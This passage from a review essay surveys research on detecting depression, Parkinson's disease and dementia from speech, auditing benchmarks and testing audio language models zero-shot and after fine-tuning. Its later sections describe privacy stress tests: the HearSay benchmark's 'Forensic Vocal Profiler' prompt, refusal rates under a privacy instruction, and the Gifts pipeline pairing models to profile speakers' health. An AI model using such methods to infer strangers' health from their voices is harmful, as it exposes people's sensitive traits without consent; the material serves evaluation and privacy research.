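| Kintsugi | 0.510 | 0.645 | 0.706 | 0.708 |

Kintsugi's two scores for pregnant participants come from the same recordings of the same 136 people. Only the questionnaire used to determine who counted as depressed was different.

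### Why the questionnaire mattered

The PHQ-8 includes questions about sleep, appetite and energy as well as mood. Someone 22 weeks pregnant can sleep badly, feel exhausted and eat differently without being depressed. Each question scores up to 3 points, so those three can contribute 9 of the 10 points needed for a positive result. The questions on the Edinburgh scale are mainly about feelings.

The Kintsugi score correlated more strongly with crying (r = 0.26), sadness (0.21) and feeling overwhelmed (0.20) than with any PHQ-8 item, the highest of which was fatigue (0.11). All of these correlations are weak, and of the 17 questions tested, only crying remained significant after correction. Wiley and colleagues offer this pattern as a possible explanation.

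It would explain why the model, which Kintsugi trained on PHQ-9 answers, failed among pregnant participants against almost the same questionnaire and did better against one it had not been trained on. In the general population, poor sleep and low energy tend to accompany low mood, so a model that picks up only distress can still predict the total PHQ-9 score. Pregnancy weakens that link. Consistent with this explanation, Abramenko and colleagues report that their model's depression and anxiety scores correlated at 0.999, although people's answers to the two questionnaires correlated at only 0.846. The model in effect produces a single score, possibly for general distress, though its developers leave the cause open.

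Wiley and colleagues did not plan the comparison between questionnaires in advance. The difference of 0.135 has a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.248 and an unadjusted p-value of 0.02, and they say the result needs independent replication. Their version of the Edinburgh scale also differed from the published one. The survey platform offered the same four answers to every question, so the team had to rescore the responses, and they left out the question on self-harm. The usual cut-off of 10 is therefore not validated for this version, and 73.5% of participants reached it, compared with 55.8% on the PHQ-8. Participants filled in both questionnaires themselves on a single day, and no clinician interviewed them.

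The speaking task may matter as well. Kintsugi's model scored 0.653 against the Edinburgh scale on talk about the pregnancy, 0.597 on the other topic and 0.544 on the reading passage, with overlapping intervals. One possible reason is that the model uses people's words. Abramenko and colleagues trained one part of it to reproduce, from the sound, the representation that a text model forms from the transcript, although the model takes only sound as input and its model card, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, describes it as working exclusively on acoustic properties.

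They also measured how much the model's performance depends on the words people say. They cloned the voices from 590 test recordings and had every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. The AUC fell from 0.79 on the original recordings to 0.69, and a passage from *1984* gave 0.67. The model was unused to synthetic speech, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, it kept much of its performance when every clone read the same words, and this is some of the better evidence that depression affects the voice itself. The clones might also have copied traces of the original microphone, so some of the remaining signal could come from the recording.

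### An audit of the benchmarks

Much of the field compares its detectors on the E-DAIC interviews, where researchers train on 163 people, tune on 56 and report results on a final 56. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) checked whether such a small test can rank detectors. They built 96 versions of a detector from different mixes of audio, video and text, and ranked them twice, once by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test and once on the test itself. The version ranked first in cross-validation came 20th on the test, and the version ranked first on the test came 41st in cross-validation. No version made the top three in both rankings. When the researchers redrew the 56 test participants at random 4,000 times, the version that had won the test stayed first in only 32.3% of the draws.

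They then tested two published detectors with nearly perfect scores on other collections. The first reads transcripts of Chinese interviews and had an AUC of about 0.98 on its original collection. On two other Chinese collections, its AUC was 0.672 on one and between 0.422 and 0.564 on the other, depending on the severity cutoff for depression. The second combines audio and text from Italian interviews and correctly classified about 96% of the speakers in its original collection. On other collections, its AUC ranged from 0.425 to 0.630. Its audio part alone did better on some collections, with an AUC of 0.768 on a Chinese one, but reached only 0.518 on E-DAIC. The text part uses an Italian language model, so its failure on Chinese and English was predictable.

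The audit also tested what E-DAIC detectors respond to. A language model picked out passages where each participant talked about symptoms and passages where they didn't. Text detectors, which score from 0 to 1, scored the symptom-heavy passages 0.42 higher on average. Audio detectors scored both kinds nearly the same, with a difference of −0.004. Describing symptoms is legitimate evidence of depression, but a detector that depends on it will have little to use when someone asks about a pharmacy. The audio result is ambiguous, because a detector would score both kinds of passage alike if it picked up a lasting quality of the voice or if it picked up almost nothing.

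Ishikawa and Duke gave transcripts of the full interviews to gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose text model, and asked it to estimate each person's PHQ-8 answers. Without any training on the collection, it reached an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.647 for a classifier they had trained on the participants' words. But the interviews cover symptoms directly, and they had to set the cut-off near 0.15 instead of 0.5 to get good yes-or-no answers.

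### Population, task and outcome

Wiley and colleagues conclude that a validation claim should name the population, the speaking task and the questionnaire together. A study that Uy and colleagues describe supports including the task, because speech from a picture description predicted loneliness, while free storytelling by the same people did not. Kintsugi's model card limits the input to one person speaking English, preferably for at least 30 seconds, and includes a warning about noise.

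None of this is settled for a general assistant. The man asking about the pharmacy speaks for five seconds, may have the television on, and belongs to no study population. If the assistant tells him he sounds depressed, it isn't clear whether a PHQ-8 score of at least 10, a psychiatrist's diagnosis or a bad week would make the remark correct. The pregnancy study suggests that a model can do better than chance on one of these standards and no better than chance on another. The model's output wouldn't show whether it was doing better than chance. Wiley and colleagues found that the distribution of Kintsugi's scores looked the same whether the model was discriminating at 0.71 or at 0.51. A developer could add a separate check for unfamiliar recordings, since the features contain enough information to recognise them, but someone would first have to decide which recordings count as familiar.

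### Larger and more varied training data

Most detectors may fail on new people because they learned from a few dozen speakers in one room, in which case more varied data would fix the problem. The best support for this explanation is Kintsugi's model, whose AUC fell from 0.79 on its own collection to 0.71 on outside interviews, a much smaller drop than the German classifier's. Abramenko and colleagues also compared neural networks of similar size as starting points. One first trained on about 680,000 hours of general speech reached 0.668, while two trained on about 4,000 hours reached 0.640 and 0.630. The first had learned to transcribe speech and the others to recognise speakers, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the difference.

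Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, tested a model from Ellipsis Health on real phone calls between members of an American health insurer and their case managers. The company refined its model on 1,336 calls and then scored 671 others without seeing the callers' questionnaire results. Annotators had removed the part of each call in which the case manager asked the questionnaire's questions. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83 across four severity cut-offs. This is good evidence that detection can work in ordinary conversation. However, the test calls came from the same insurer as the refinement calls, and the model used callers' words as well as their voices. Many of the case managers were mental health professionals, so callers probably talked about how they felt. Some of the authors worked for Ellipsis.

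Combining small collections is an easier way to get variety, but it can produce misleading scores. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection*, pooled five collections in English, Mandarin and Italian, with 590 speakers. In ordinary cross-validation, six kinds of speech features gave AUCs of 0.63 to 0.73. With one whole collection held out at a time, the AUCs were 0.43 to 0.48.

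The gap arises because the share of depressed speakers ranged from 11% to 52% across the collections, and a classifier can tell the collections apart by sound. Suppose a classifier recognises only the collection and gives everyone in it the same score, the share of its speakers who are depressed. If collection $k$ has $P_k$ depressed and $N_k$ healthy speakers, a share $p_k$ of them depressed, and the totals are $P$ and $N$, then

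$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{p_j > p_k} P_j N_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{p_j = p_k} P_j N_k}{P N}$$

The first sum counts pairs in which the depressed speaker comes from the collection with more depression, and the second counts each tie as half a pair. With two collections of 100 people, one with 50 depressed and the other with 10, the first sum is 50 × 90 = 4,500, and there are 50 × 50 + 10 × 90 = 3,400 ties. The AUC is (4,500 + 1,700) / (60 × 140) ≈ 0.74, although the classifier does not detect depression. For the five real collections, the AUC is 0.697.

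When Polak and colleagues removed speakers until every collection had the same share of depressed people, the gap for one set of features shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing a similar number of speakers without changing the shares made almost no difference. The experiment used simple classifiers and far fewer people than Kintsugi did, so very large collections could still help. But it means that a good score on mixed data is weak evidence of transfer unless the researchers also hold out an entire source.

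Some detectors have transferred better. In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025), acoustic detectors lost only a little accuracy on people with multiple sclerosis, which can itself affect speech. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports weighted F1 scores mostly above 0.70 to 0.80 when dementia or depression detectors moved between English collections, but poor results across languages and speaking tasks. The ADReSS and Pitt dementia collections share recordings, so transfer between them is easier than it looks.

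An audio language model may have trained on more varied speech than any of these detectors. Kintsugi built its model by adapting Whisper, from the same encoder family that Qwen2-Audio uses, with questionnaire answers from 23,743 people. The results are evidence that such an encoder can pick up signs of depression after this kind of training. A general model trains without those answers, and varied speech alone may not teach it which differences between voices are associated with depression.

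## Tests of audio language models on health conditions

Kintsugi made its depression detector by fine-tuning a Whisper encoder, which means training it further, in this case on recordings labelled with questionnaire scores. Qwen2-Audio also uses a Whisper encoder, but *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM* (Shahin, Ahmed and Epps, 2025) describes no such training for it. If the encoder preserves signs of illness even without it, Qwen2-Audio might be able to report them when asked, or after a little more training.

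Alibaba's researchers built Qwen2-Audio by attaching the Whisper large-v3 encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They first froze the language model and trained only the encoder on about 30 tasks, including transcription, speaker recognition, age estimation and emotion detection. The last three depend much more than transcription does on pitch, pace and voice quality. The encoder is therefore more likely to retain signs of illness than its origin in a speech recogniser suggests.

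There is also direct evidence that a Whisper encoder retains signs of dementia. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a small Whisper encoder's output for recordings from the ADReSS dementia collection. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.877. But the encoder's output also represents the words spoken, so the classifier may have relied on what people said as well as how they sounded.

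### What speech encoders retain

Many illnesses change speech less than dementia does. Krongauz, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *HPP-Voice*, recorded 6,760 Hebrew-speaking adults counting aloud for 30 seconds. They linked the 7,188 recordings to up to 15 conditions and traits, including asthma, smoking, depression, anxiety, migraine and sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. They then ran the recordings through 14 neural networks that produce embeddings, not including Whisper. Some were trained on general speech and others to recognise speakers or emotions.

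Every kind of embedding revealed the speaker's sex, with AUCs of at least 0.92. Sleep apnoea affected 14.9% of the men and 4.7% of the women, so a classifier could have scored well on sleep apnoea just by detecting sex. The researchers therefore trained separate classifiers for men and women, gave each one the speaker's age, and compared it with a classifier that used only age.

Sleep apnoea had the most reliable labels, because most came from devices that monitored people over three nights. Among men, age alone gave an AUC of 0.57. The best embedding, from a network trained to recognise speakers, raised it to 0.64. Body weight raises the risk of sleep apnoea and may also affect the voice, but the comparison did not adjust for it.

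People reported most of the other conditions themselves. The best scores were similar, at 0.61 for asthma and 0.65 for insomnia in men, and 0.61 for smoking and 0.59 for anxiety in women. Only about 1.2% of the men had insomnia, roughly two dozen people, so that score is very uncertain. Each score also comes from the best of several networks.

Krongauz and colleagues used only the first five seconds of each recording, about as long as the question about the pharmacy. The recordings came from studio microphones, though, and everyone said the same words. The results suggest that general speech encoders retain a little information about common conditions beyond age and sex. The results can't show what encoders retain about Parkinson's disease, because the study excluded people who had it.

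### Parkinson's disease in four languages

Kabir and Munira ran their zero-shot test on four collections of recordings. The audio models Qwen2-Audio, Pengi and Audio-Reasoner received the sound, while LLaMA 3, a text model with 8 billion parameters, received the list of 71 acoustic measurements. The table gives balanced accuracy, with the AUC in brackets.

| Recordings | LLaMA 3, measurements | Qwen2-Audio | Pengi | Audio-Reasoner |
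|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali conversation, 120 people | 83.3% (0.901) | 50.0% (0.536) | 58.3% (0.617) | 50.8% (0.534) |
| English reading, 37 people | 50.7% (0.702) | 53.0% (0.506) | 29.8% (0.268) | 69.5% (0.609) |
| Italian set sentences, 50 people | 51.8% (0.805) | 54.9% (0.472) | 32.6% (0.188) | 52.0% (0.395) |
| Spanish free speech, 76 people | 52.6% (0.486) | 63.0% (0.519) | 53.0% (0.517) | 63.9% (0.676) |

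The 12 results for the audio models average 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best result, 69.5%, comes from a test on 37 people and has a 95% interval of 56% to 81%. In that test, Audio-Reasoner flagged 7 of 16 patients and 1 of 21 healthy speakers. With the same prompt, it flagged nearly everyone in the Bengali recordings. Someone who tried the model on a relative's voice could not know which behaviour to expect.

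LLaMA 3 did far better on the Bengali recordings, where it flagged 52 of the 60 patients and 12 of the 60 healthy speakers. Kabir and Munira took their list of measurements from the paper that introduced this collection, so the list may suit this collection better than the others. The patients' recordings could also differ from the healthy speakers' in ways unrelated to illness.

On the Italian recordings, LLaMA 3 had a good AUC and a balanced accuracy near chance. The two measures are closely related, which makes the gap easier to interpret. Suppose that a researcher has only a model's yes or no answers. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, and with each tie counting as half a correct pair,

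$$\text{AUC} = s\,c + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(1-c) + (1-s)c\right] = \frac{s+c}{2}$$

which is the balanced accuracy. Any gap between the two measures must therefore come from how the model's scores rank people who received the same answer. Here those are the 49 Italian speakers whom LLaMA 3 called healthy, and a lower cut-off would have separated the patients among them far better. The same is true to a lesser degree of the English recordings. On the Spanish ones the AUC was also at chance, so no cut-off would have helped.

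Pengi's AUC of 0.188 on the Italian recordings is further from chance than LLaMA 3's. In about 81% of pairs of one ill and one healthy speaker, Pengi gave the healthy speaker the higher score. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.812, but nobody would know to do that without labelled recordings, and on the Bengali collection its scores were slightly better than chance without reversal. The Italian recordings of the two groups clearly differ in some way, but it is unknown whether the difference comes from the illness or the recording conditions.

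### Dementia and cognitive impairment

Shahin and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio 507 recordings of English and Mandarin speakers, aged 61 to 87, describing pictures. Of these, 285 came from people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that can precede dementia. The researchers wrote five kinds of prompt with five wordings each and reported the best wording of each kind. The best of these 25 prompts, all tested on the same recordings, reached a balanced accuracy of only 57.5%. It told the model it was hearing an older person describe a picture for a clinician.

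On the collection's official test set, a majority vote over five prompts reached 59%. Shahin and colleagues describe this as comparable to detectors trained on the collection, but those detectors scored only 46% to 59%, so the comparison mostly shows that the task is hard. The prompts' wording may also have lowered the score, because they called the healthy option "Normal Cognitive Decline", which could describe a patient.

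*CogBench* (Rui, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open audio models, giving them each recording together with its transcript. It scored the answers with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible diagnosis. On English recordings with two possible answers, the best score was 66.1%, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. On two Mandarin collections with three possible answers (Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or healthy), no model scored above 33%, about what random guessing would score.

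The researchers also tried adding a list of signs that clinicians look for, such as reduced fluency and changes in vocabulary. With this list and no request to reason step by step, Qwen2-Audio scored 33.02% on the English recordings in all five runs. The model apparently diagnosed every speaker with Alzheimer's disease, which would give exactly this score. Of the 71 test speakers, 35 had the disease, so labelling all 71 as ill gives an F1 score of 2 × 35 / (71 + 35) = 0.6604 for Alzheimer's and 0 for the other group, which averages 33.02%.

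Asking the models to reason step by step raised some scores, but the reasoning was often poor. In one case, a speaker with full marks on a standard 30-point test of memory and thinking broke off mid-sentence at the end of a recording, which the models took as a sign of impairment. In another, a 75-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease spoke fluently but said very little, and the model repeatedly classified him as healthy because his sentences were coherent.

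Wang, Rezaii and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with both recordings and transcripts. Its zero-shot AUC was 0.476 on ADReSS and 0.770 on LEADS, a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease with more than 300 participants. The LEADS score varied widely between the ten test groups (standard deviation 0.18). In earlier research they cite, the same model reached 83.3% on ADReSS when the prompt included solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Such a prompt is not zero-shot, but a user could write one without changing the model.

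### Depression in clinical interviews

The highest zero-shot scores for depression come from interviews about mental health. Ali, Fouda and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health*, used all 275 interviews in E-DAIC, which last 16 minutes on average. They found 20 people who met the questionnaire cut-off for depression but were labelled not depressed. Correcting these errors raised the number of participants labelled depressed from 66 to 86, so studies that used the original labels evaluated their detectors against some incorrect ones.

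They tested six versions of Google's Gemini on the sound and on a transcript, and five of the six on both together, with three different prompts. The newest version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached these balanced accuracies:

| Prompt | Transcript | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 73.0% | 69.3% | 72.8% |
| 3 | 77.3% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The wording of the prompt changed the audio score by almost 10 percentage points, while the average scores for transcripts and audio differed by less than one point. DeepSeek-R1, which received only transcripts, had the highest score, at 79.8%. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the best transcript score was 77.0% and the best audio score was 74.5%.

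The audio given to Gemini contained the words of both the participants and the interviewer, so the similar scores don't show that sound is as informative as words. In an excerpt that Ali and colleagues print, the interviewer asks whether the person has ever had a diagnosis of PTSD, and the person says yes. A model can classify that interview correctly from the words alone.

### Words and sound

Recordings in which everyone says the same words are a cleaner test of whether models can use the sound of a voice. The English and Italian speakers in Kabir and Munira's study read set texts or repeated set sentences, and the three audio models averaged 48.6% balanced accuracy on these recordings. Parkinson's disease affects speech mainly in how it sounds, so it should be one of the easier illnesses to hear. LLaMA 3's AUCs of 0.702 and 0.805 on the measurements suggest that the recordings contained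 usable differences between the groups, but the audio models could not turn these into correct answers.

For dementia, most of the usable information seems to be in the words. Wang, Rezaii and colleagues trained small classifiers on the vectors that a language model computes internally as it processes its input, known as its hidden states. They varied what the model received:

| Input | ADReSS, AUC | LEADS, AUC |
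|---|---|---|
| Audio only (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) | 0.628 | 0.663 |
| Transcript only (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 0.847 | 0.873 |
| Both (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) | 0.889 | 0.944 |

Adding the sound to the transcript improved the results, although some of the gain could come from using a different model. The audio-only score on ADReSS is much lower than the 0.877 that a classifier on a Whisper encoder achieved. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B may lose information between its encoder and its last layer, where the researchers took the vectors. The two classifiers also differed in how they combined the vectors from different parts of a recording, so the comparison is only suggestive.

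Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) report the opposite result in *Unifying Acoustic Features and Text with Multimodal LLMs for Neurodegenerative Screening*. They connected newly trained sound encoders to a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters and trained it to separate healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. Sound alone gave an AUC of 0.903 and transcripts alone 0.647. But the transcript-only version had an average recall of 0.333 across the three groups, the score a model gets by giving everyone the same label. It had not learned the task, so its result can't show that words contain little information.

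The sound result may also be too high. The 83 healthy people contributed 218 samples, fewer than three each on average, while the 29 people with Alzheimer's disease contributed 356, about 12 each. If the healthy people did only some of the study's five speaking tasks, the model could have separated the groups partly by recognising the task. The test set was also small, with about 31 people, about six of them with Alzheimer's disease.

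Another approach is to ask a model to describe a voice without naming an illness. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio on recordings of 160 home visits to 77 patients. They took up to 30 seconds of each patient's speech and told the model to ignore the words. A separate text model, GPT-4.1, scored how ill each patient was from notes on the conversation and vital signs such as blood pressure. GPT-4o-audio often described the healthiest patients' voices as "smooth" and "soft". It often described the sickest patients' voices as "slightly breathy", "slightly raspy" and "slightly hoarse", and more often described their speech as monotone and hesitant.

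These descriptions resemble the ones clinicians use, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether they could identify illness in an individual patient. Sicker patients may also have been older, and the researchers could not rule out that the model used the patients' words despite being told not to. GPT-4o-audio identified the speaker's sex correctly in 86% of the recordings and Qwen2-Audio in 81%, but 54 of the 77 patients were women, so a model that always answered "female" would have been right about 70% of the time. Models that make this many mistakes about sex in ordinary home recordings are unlikely to report a slight tremor reliably. GPT-4o-audio declined to make a clinical judgement from sound alone, so its descriptions may understate what it could infer.

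### After a little training

A model that fails a zero-shot test may still contain the information needed to answer correctly. When Wang, Rezaii and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B about ADReSS speakers, its AUC was 0.476. When they left the model unchanged and trained a two-layer classifier on its hidden states, the AUC was 0.889. On LEADS, the same step raised the AUC from 0.770 to 0.944. The classifier was tiny compared with the model, which has 7 billion parameters. The model's hidden states contained the relevant information, mostly from the words, but the model could not use it to answer the question.

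Changing the model itself also takes little data. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. With $d$ = 3,000 and $r$ = 8, the value that Zhang and colleagues used, that means 48,000 numbers instead of 9 million, about 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on one professional graphics card.

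Rui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio with LoRA. Training on 166 English recordings raised its macro-F1 on English from 56% to 75%. Training on 280 Mandarin recordings raised its score on the same Mandarin collection from 19% to 71%, and training on a fifth of those recordings raised it to 58%. Part of the Mandarin gain may reflect age rather than illness, because the patients and healthy speakers in that collection differ in age. Rui and colleagues suspect that this difference helps explain why much simpler networks, trained only on that collection, scored up to 86%.

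After training on the Mandarin collection, the adapted model scored 51% on recordings from older people in community centres in Jiangsu, China, up from 26%. After training on the English recordings, it scored only 28% there. Transfer was better between the two English-language collections that Wang, Rezaii and colleagues used. Their classifier on hidden states scored 0.775 on LEADS after training on ADReSS, and 0.782 in the other direction. Both scores are well below those from training and testing on the same collection, but far better than most results for depression detectors on new populations. Dementia changes the words people choose, and a change of microphone probably affects word choice less than it affects acoustic measurements.

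Training a model to explain its answers had mixed effects. Wang, Rezaii and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write an explanation for each diagnosis, then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to produce similar ones. Adding the trained model's explanations to the input of the hidden-state classifier raised the AUC on ADReSS from 0.889 to 0.936 but lowered it on LEADS from 0.944 to 0.913. Predictions were correct more often when the explanation mentioned repeated words or self-correction than when it mentioned the coherence of the story. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

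Anyone can download the weights of the Qwen models and adapt them this way. Labelled recordings are harder to obtain. E-DAIC, for example, requires a data use agreement. A company that already holds recordings of its customers and some information about their health would not face that obstacle. Outsiders can't read the hidden states of a closed model such as Gemini, so the published scores reflect only the answers it gives. The developer can read the hidden states and could extract more health information from them.

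None of these studies tested the voice models that OpenAI, Google or Alibaba released in 2026. Wang, Rezaii and colleagues did use a recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but gave it the LEADS transcripts rather than the recordings, to protect patients' privacy. Most of the audio models in the zero-shot tests are small, and the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-audio, are now old. It isn't clear how much a newer model would improve these scores. Averaged over the three prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at detecting depression from audio (74.6% against 74.9%). But a classifier on the hidden states of the newer and larger Qwen3-Omni-30B distinguished Alzheimer's disease from other cognitive impairments in LEADS with an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.839 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Newer models may encode more information about a speaker's health without yet being better at reporting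 it.

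## Tests of speaker profiling and refusal by audio language models

The tests so far measured whether a model could give the right diagnosis when researchers asked for one. Privacy also depends on whether a model will give a diagnosis to a stranger who has a recording, and on whether a speaker's voice changes the model's behaviour when nobody asks about the voice.

### The HearSay benchmark

Wang, Lin and colleagues released the HearSay benchmark in January 2026 to test how readily audio language models profile speakers. The benchmark contains 22,064 audio clips, and the researchers asked 13 models about speakers' age, gender, accent, weight, health, education, income and social class. Most clips came from public lectures, with labels from the speakers' official biographies and public records. The researchers discarded any label that a source only implied.

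The prompt gave the model the role of a "Forensic Vocal Profiler", told it to ignore the words and asked for its best inference. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as right, wrong or a refusal. Accuracy was the share of all clips a model got right, so refusals lowered it. The nine open models averaged 92.9% on gender, 25.9% on income and 14.5% on education. The paper describes these as inferences from "voiceprints", a word it uses for any acoustic trait, but in law a voiceprint is a pattern that can identify a person.

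A model can score well without using the sound at all. To check for this, the researchers also put their questions to the models with empty audio and counted how often each answer came back, a measure they call the blind bias rate. Suppose a model gives answer $c$ with frequency $b_c$ whatever recording it receives, and a share $p_c$ of the clips has that label. Its accuracy will be

$$\sum_c b_c\,p_c$$

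MERaLION, an open model, had the second-best score on income, 51.7%, but its answers to real recordings followed almost the same distribution as its answers to silence. Much of its score probably came from a default answer that happened to be correct for many speakers. If half the clips came from people with middle incomes, for example, a model that always answered "middle income" would score 50%. Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 61.2%, and its answers to the recordings differed considerably from its default answers.

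Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's scores on accent, income and education but lowered some other models' scores. These results are hard to reconcile with the main ones. For example, Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income reportedly fell by 13.7%. If that means percentage points, the drop is larger than the model's entire 2.0% accuracy in the main results.

### Coughs, laughter and sighs

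HearSay's 1,452 health clips come from VocalSound, a collection of coughs, laughter, sighs, throat clearing and similar sounds. These aren't speech, so HearSay's health result doesn't cover the signs of Parkinson's disease, depression or dementia that depend on talking, such as long pauses or imprecise consonants.

| Model | Health, accuracy | Health, refused | Gender, accuracy | Gender, refused |
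|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLION | 49.6% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 48.9% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 48.3% | 1.7% | 96.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.0% | 1.2% | 93.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 34.7% | 20.2% | 4.3% | 63.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 4.4% | 85.4% | 89.7% | 4.7% |

MERaLION's 49.6% was the highest health score of the 13 models. The paper charts a random-guessing baseline for each attribute and reports that accuracy beat the baseline on "most attributes". Its printed examples show only two health labels, healthy and ill. If those are the only labels and each covers about half of the 1,452 clips, guessing would score 50% on average, and between about 47.4% and 52.6% in 95% of trials. No model scored above that range, even when refusals are excluded.

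The examples also suggest that the models relied on sounds such as laughter and sighs. One model judged a speaker healthy because the laughter was clear and resonant. Another judged a speaker ill because of a deep, low-pitched sigh, which it linked to fatigue. Both answers were correct, but healthy people also sigh, so a sigh alone doesn't show that someone is ill.

*VoxSafeBench* (2026) also tested models on HearSay's health clips, with similar results. Kimi-Audio was right on 46.9% of the health questions it answered and GPT-4o-Audio on 44.7%. HearSay is therefore good evidence that audio models can infer gender from a voice, but it provides no evidence that they can infer illness.

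### Refusals and a privacy instruction

Nine of the 13 models refused fewer than 3% of the health questions. GPT-4o-Audio, which the paper's appendix lists as GPT-4o-mini-audio, was the strictest model overall. It refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income, but only 20% of those about health, its lowest refusal rate for any attribute.

These rates may miss some evasive answers. When GPT-4o-Audio didn't refuse a question about gender, it was right only about 12% of the time. Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so the automated judge probably marked many vague replies as wrong answers instead of refusals.

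Wang, Lin and colleagues then gave six of the models a prompt that asked them to respect privacy and avoid speculative inferences about sensitive attributes. Average refusals on health rose from 15% to 44%, but the models differed greatly:

| Model | Health refusals before | Health refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 85.4% | 94.8% |
| StepAudio2 | 0.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 1.7% | 40.6% |
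| Kimi-Audio | 0.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| MERaLION | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Almost all of the 15% came from MiniCPM-o 2.6, and the other five models averaged 1% before the change. The new prompt also dropped the "Forensic Vocal Profiler" role and called the model a helpful assistant, which may explain some of the increase. The instruction had the least effect on gender, the attribute that models infer most accurately. Refusals stayed below 1% on average for gender, while they reached 99.9% for income.

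### Gifts and the invented patients

HearSay used simple prompts, and a determined eavesdropper would put in more effort. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents Gifts, a system built to test how much such a person could extract. It pairs an audio model, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main version, with a text model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The text model reads a clip's transcript and description and writes a hint about what to listen for, and the audio model then makes an inference. The text model writes true-or-false questions about sounds that would support the inference, and the audio model answers them. If the text model finds the inference unreasonable, the audio model tries once more. The text model then combines the results from all of a person's clips into one answer.

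The researchers tested Gifts on AP², a dataset with two parts. The first contains 40 characters from six American television dramas, so any illness in it is acted. The second contains 80 invented people with at least six clips each. To create them, the researchers randomly assigned recordings with known attributes to speakers from Common Voice, a public speech collection, and used voice conversion to make each person's clips sound consistent.

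On the invented people, Gifts scored 97.8 out of 100 for health, compared with 78.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro alone. This is not an accuracy. Half of the score is for classifying the person as healthy, slightly sick or severely sick, a quarter for getting physical or mental illness right, and a quarter for naming the exact disease from six options. For a sick person, someone who guessed each part at random would expect

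$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

or about 33 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 35.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45.4 when they received only transcripts and descriptions of the clips, not far above guessing. The words gave little help, so Gifts probably got most of its health information from the sound.

That sound may include more than signs of illness. The recordings of sick people come from separate collections, each with its own rooms and microphones: TORGO for dysarthria (slurred or effortful speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles), the DAIC-WOZ interviews for mental illness, and a third source for movement disorders. A model could tell a physical from a mental illness by recognising the collection, much as classifiers identified dementia patients from the background noise in the Pitt recordings. Voice conversion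 might remove some traces of the recording conditions, but it could also add new artefacts.

Before building Gifts, the researchers gave four audio models recordings of patients and asked them to name the disease. None of the models refused. Qwen2-Audio was right 48.8% of the time, SALMONN 35.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26.5% and Qwen-Audio 4.3%, compared with 10.9% for guessing. The paper reports that every model did far better than guessing on every attribute, but Qwen-Audio did worse than guessing on disease. All the speakers had one of the six diseases, so the test can't show how often a model would call a healthy person ill.

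Gifts also outperformed people on health, scoring 100 to their 75.3. However, the 50 participants were mostly in their twenties with no stated medical training, and they judged only three of the invented people. The more robust finding is that Gifts was faster, profiling all three on 12 attributes in 8 minutes while the participants took 35.

Noise can block this profiling. When the researchers masked the speech with a mixture of white noise and the speaker's own vowels and consonants, Gifts's health score fell to 36.6, close to the score expected from guessing. Someone would have to add the noise before an eavesdropper records the voice, and it would make the speech hard for anyone to understand. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, conclude that research on attacks against audio models is well ahead of research on defences.

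### Developers' rules

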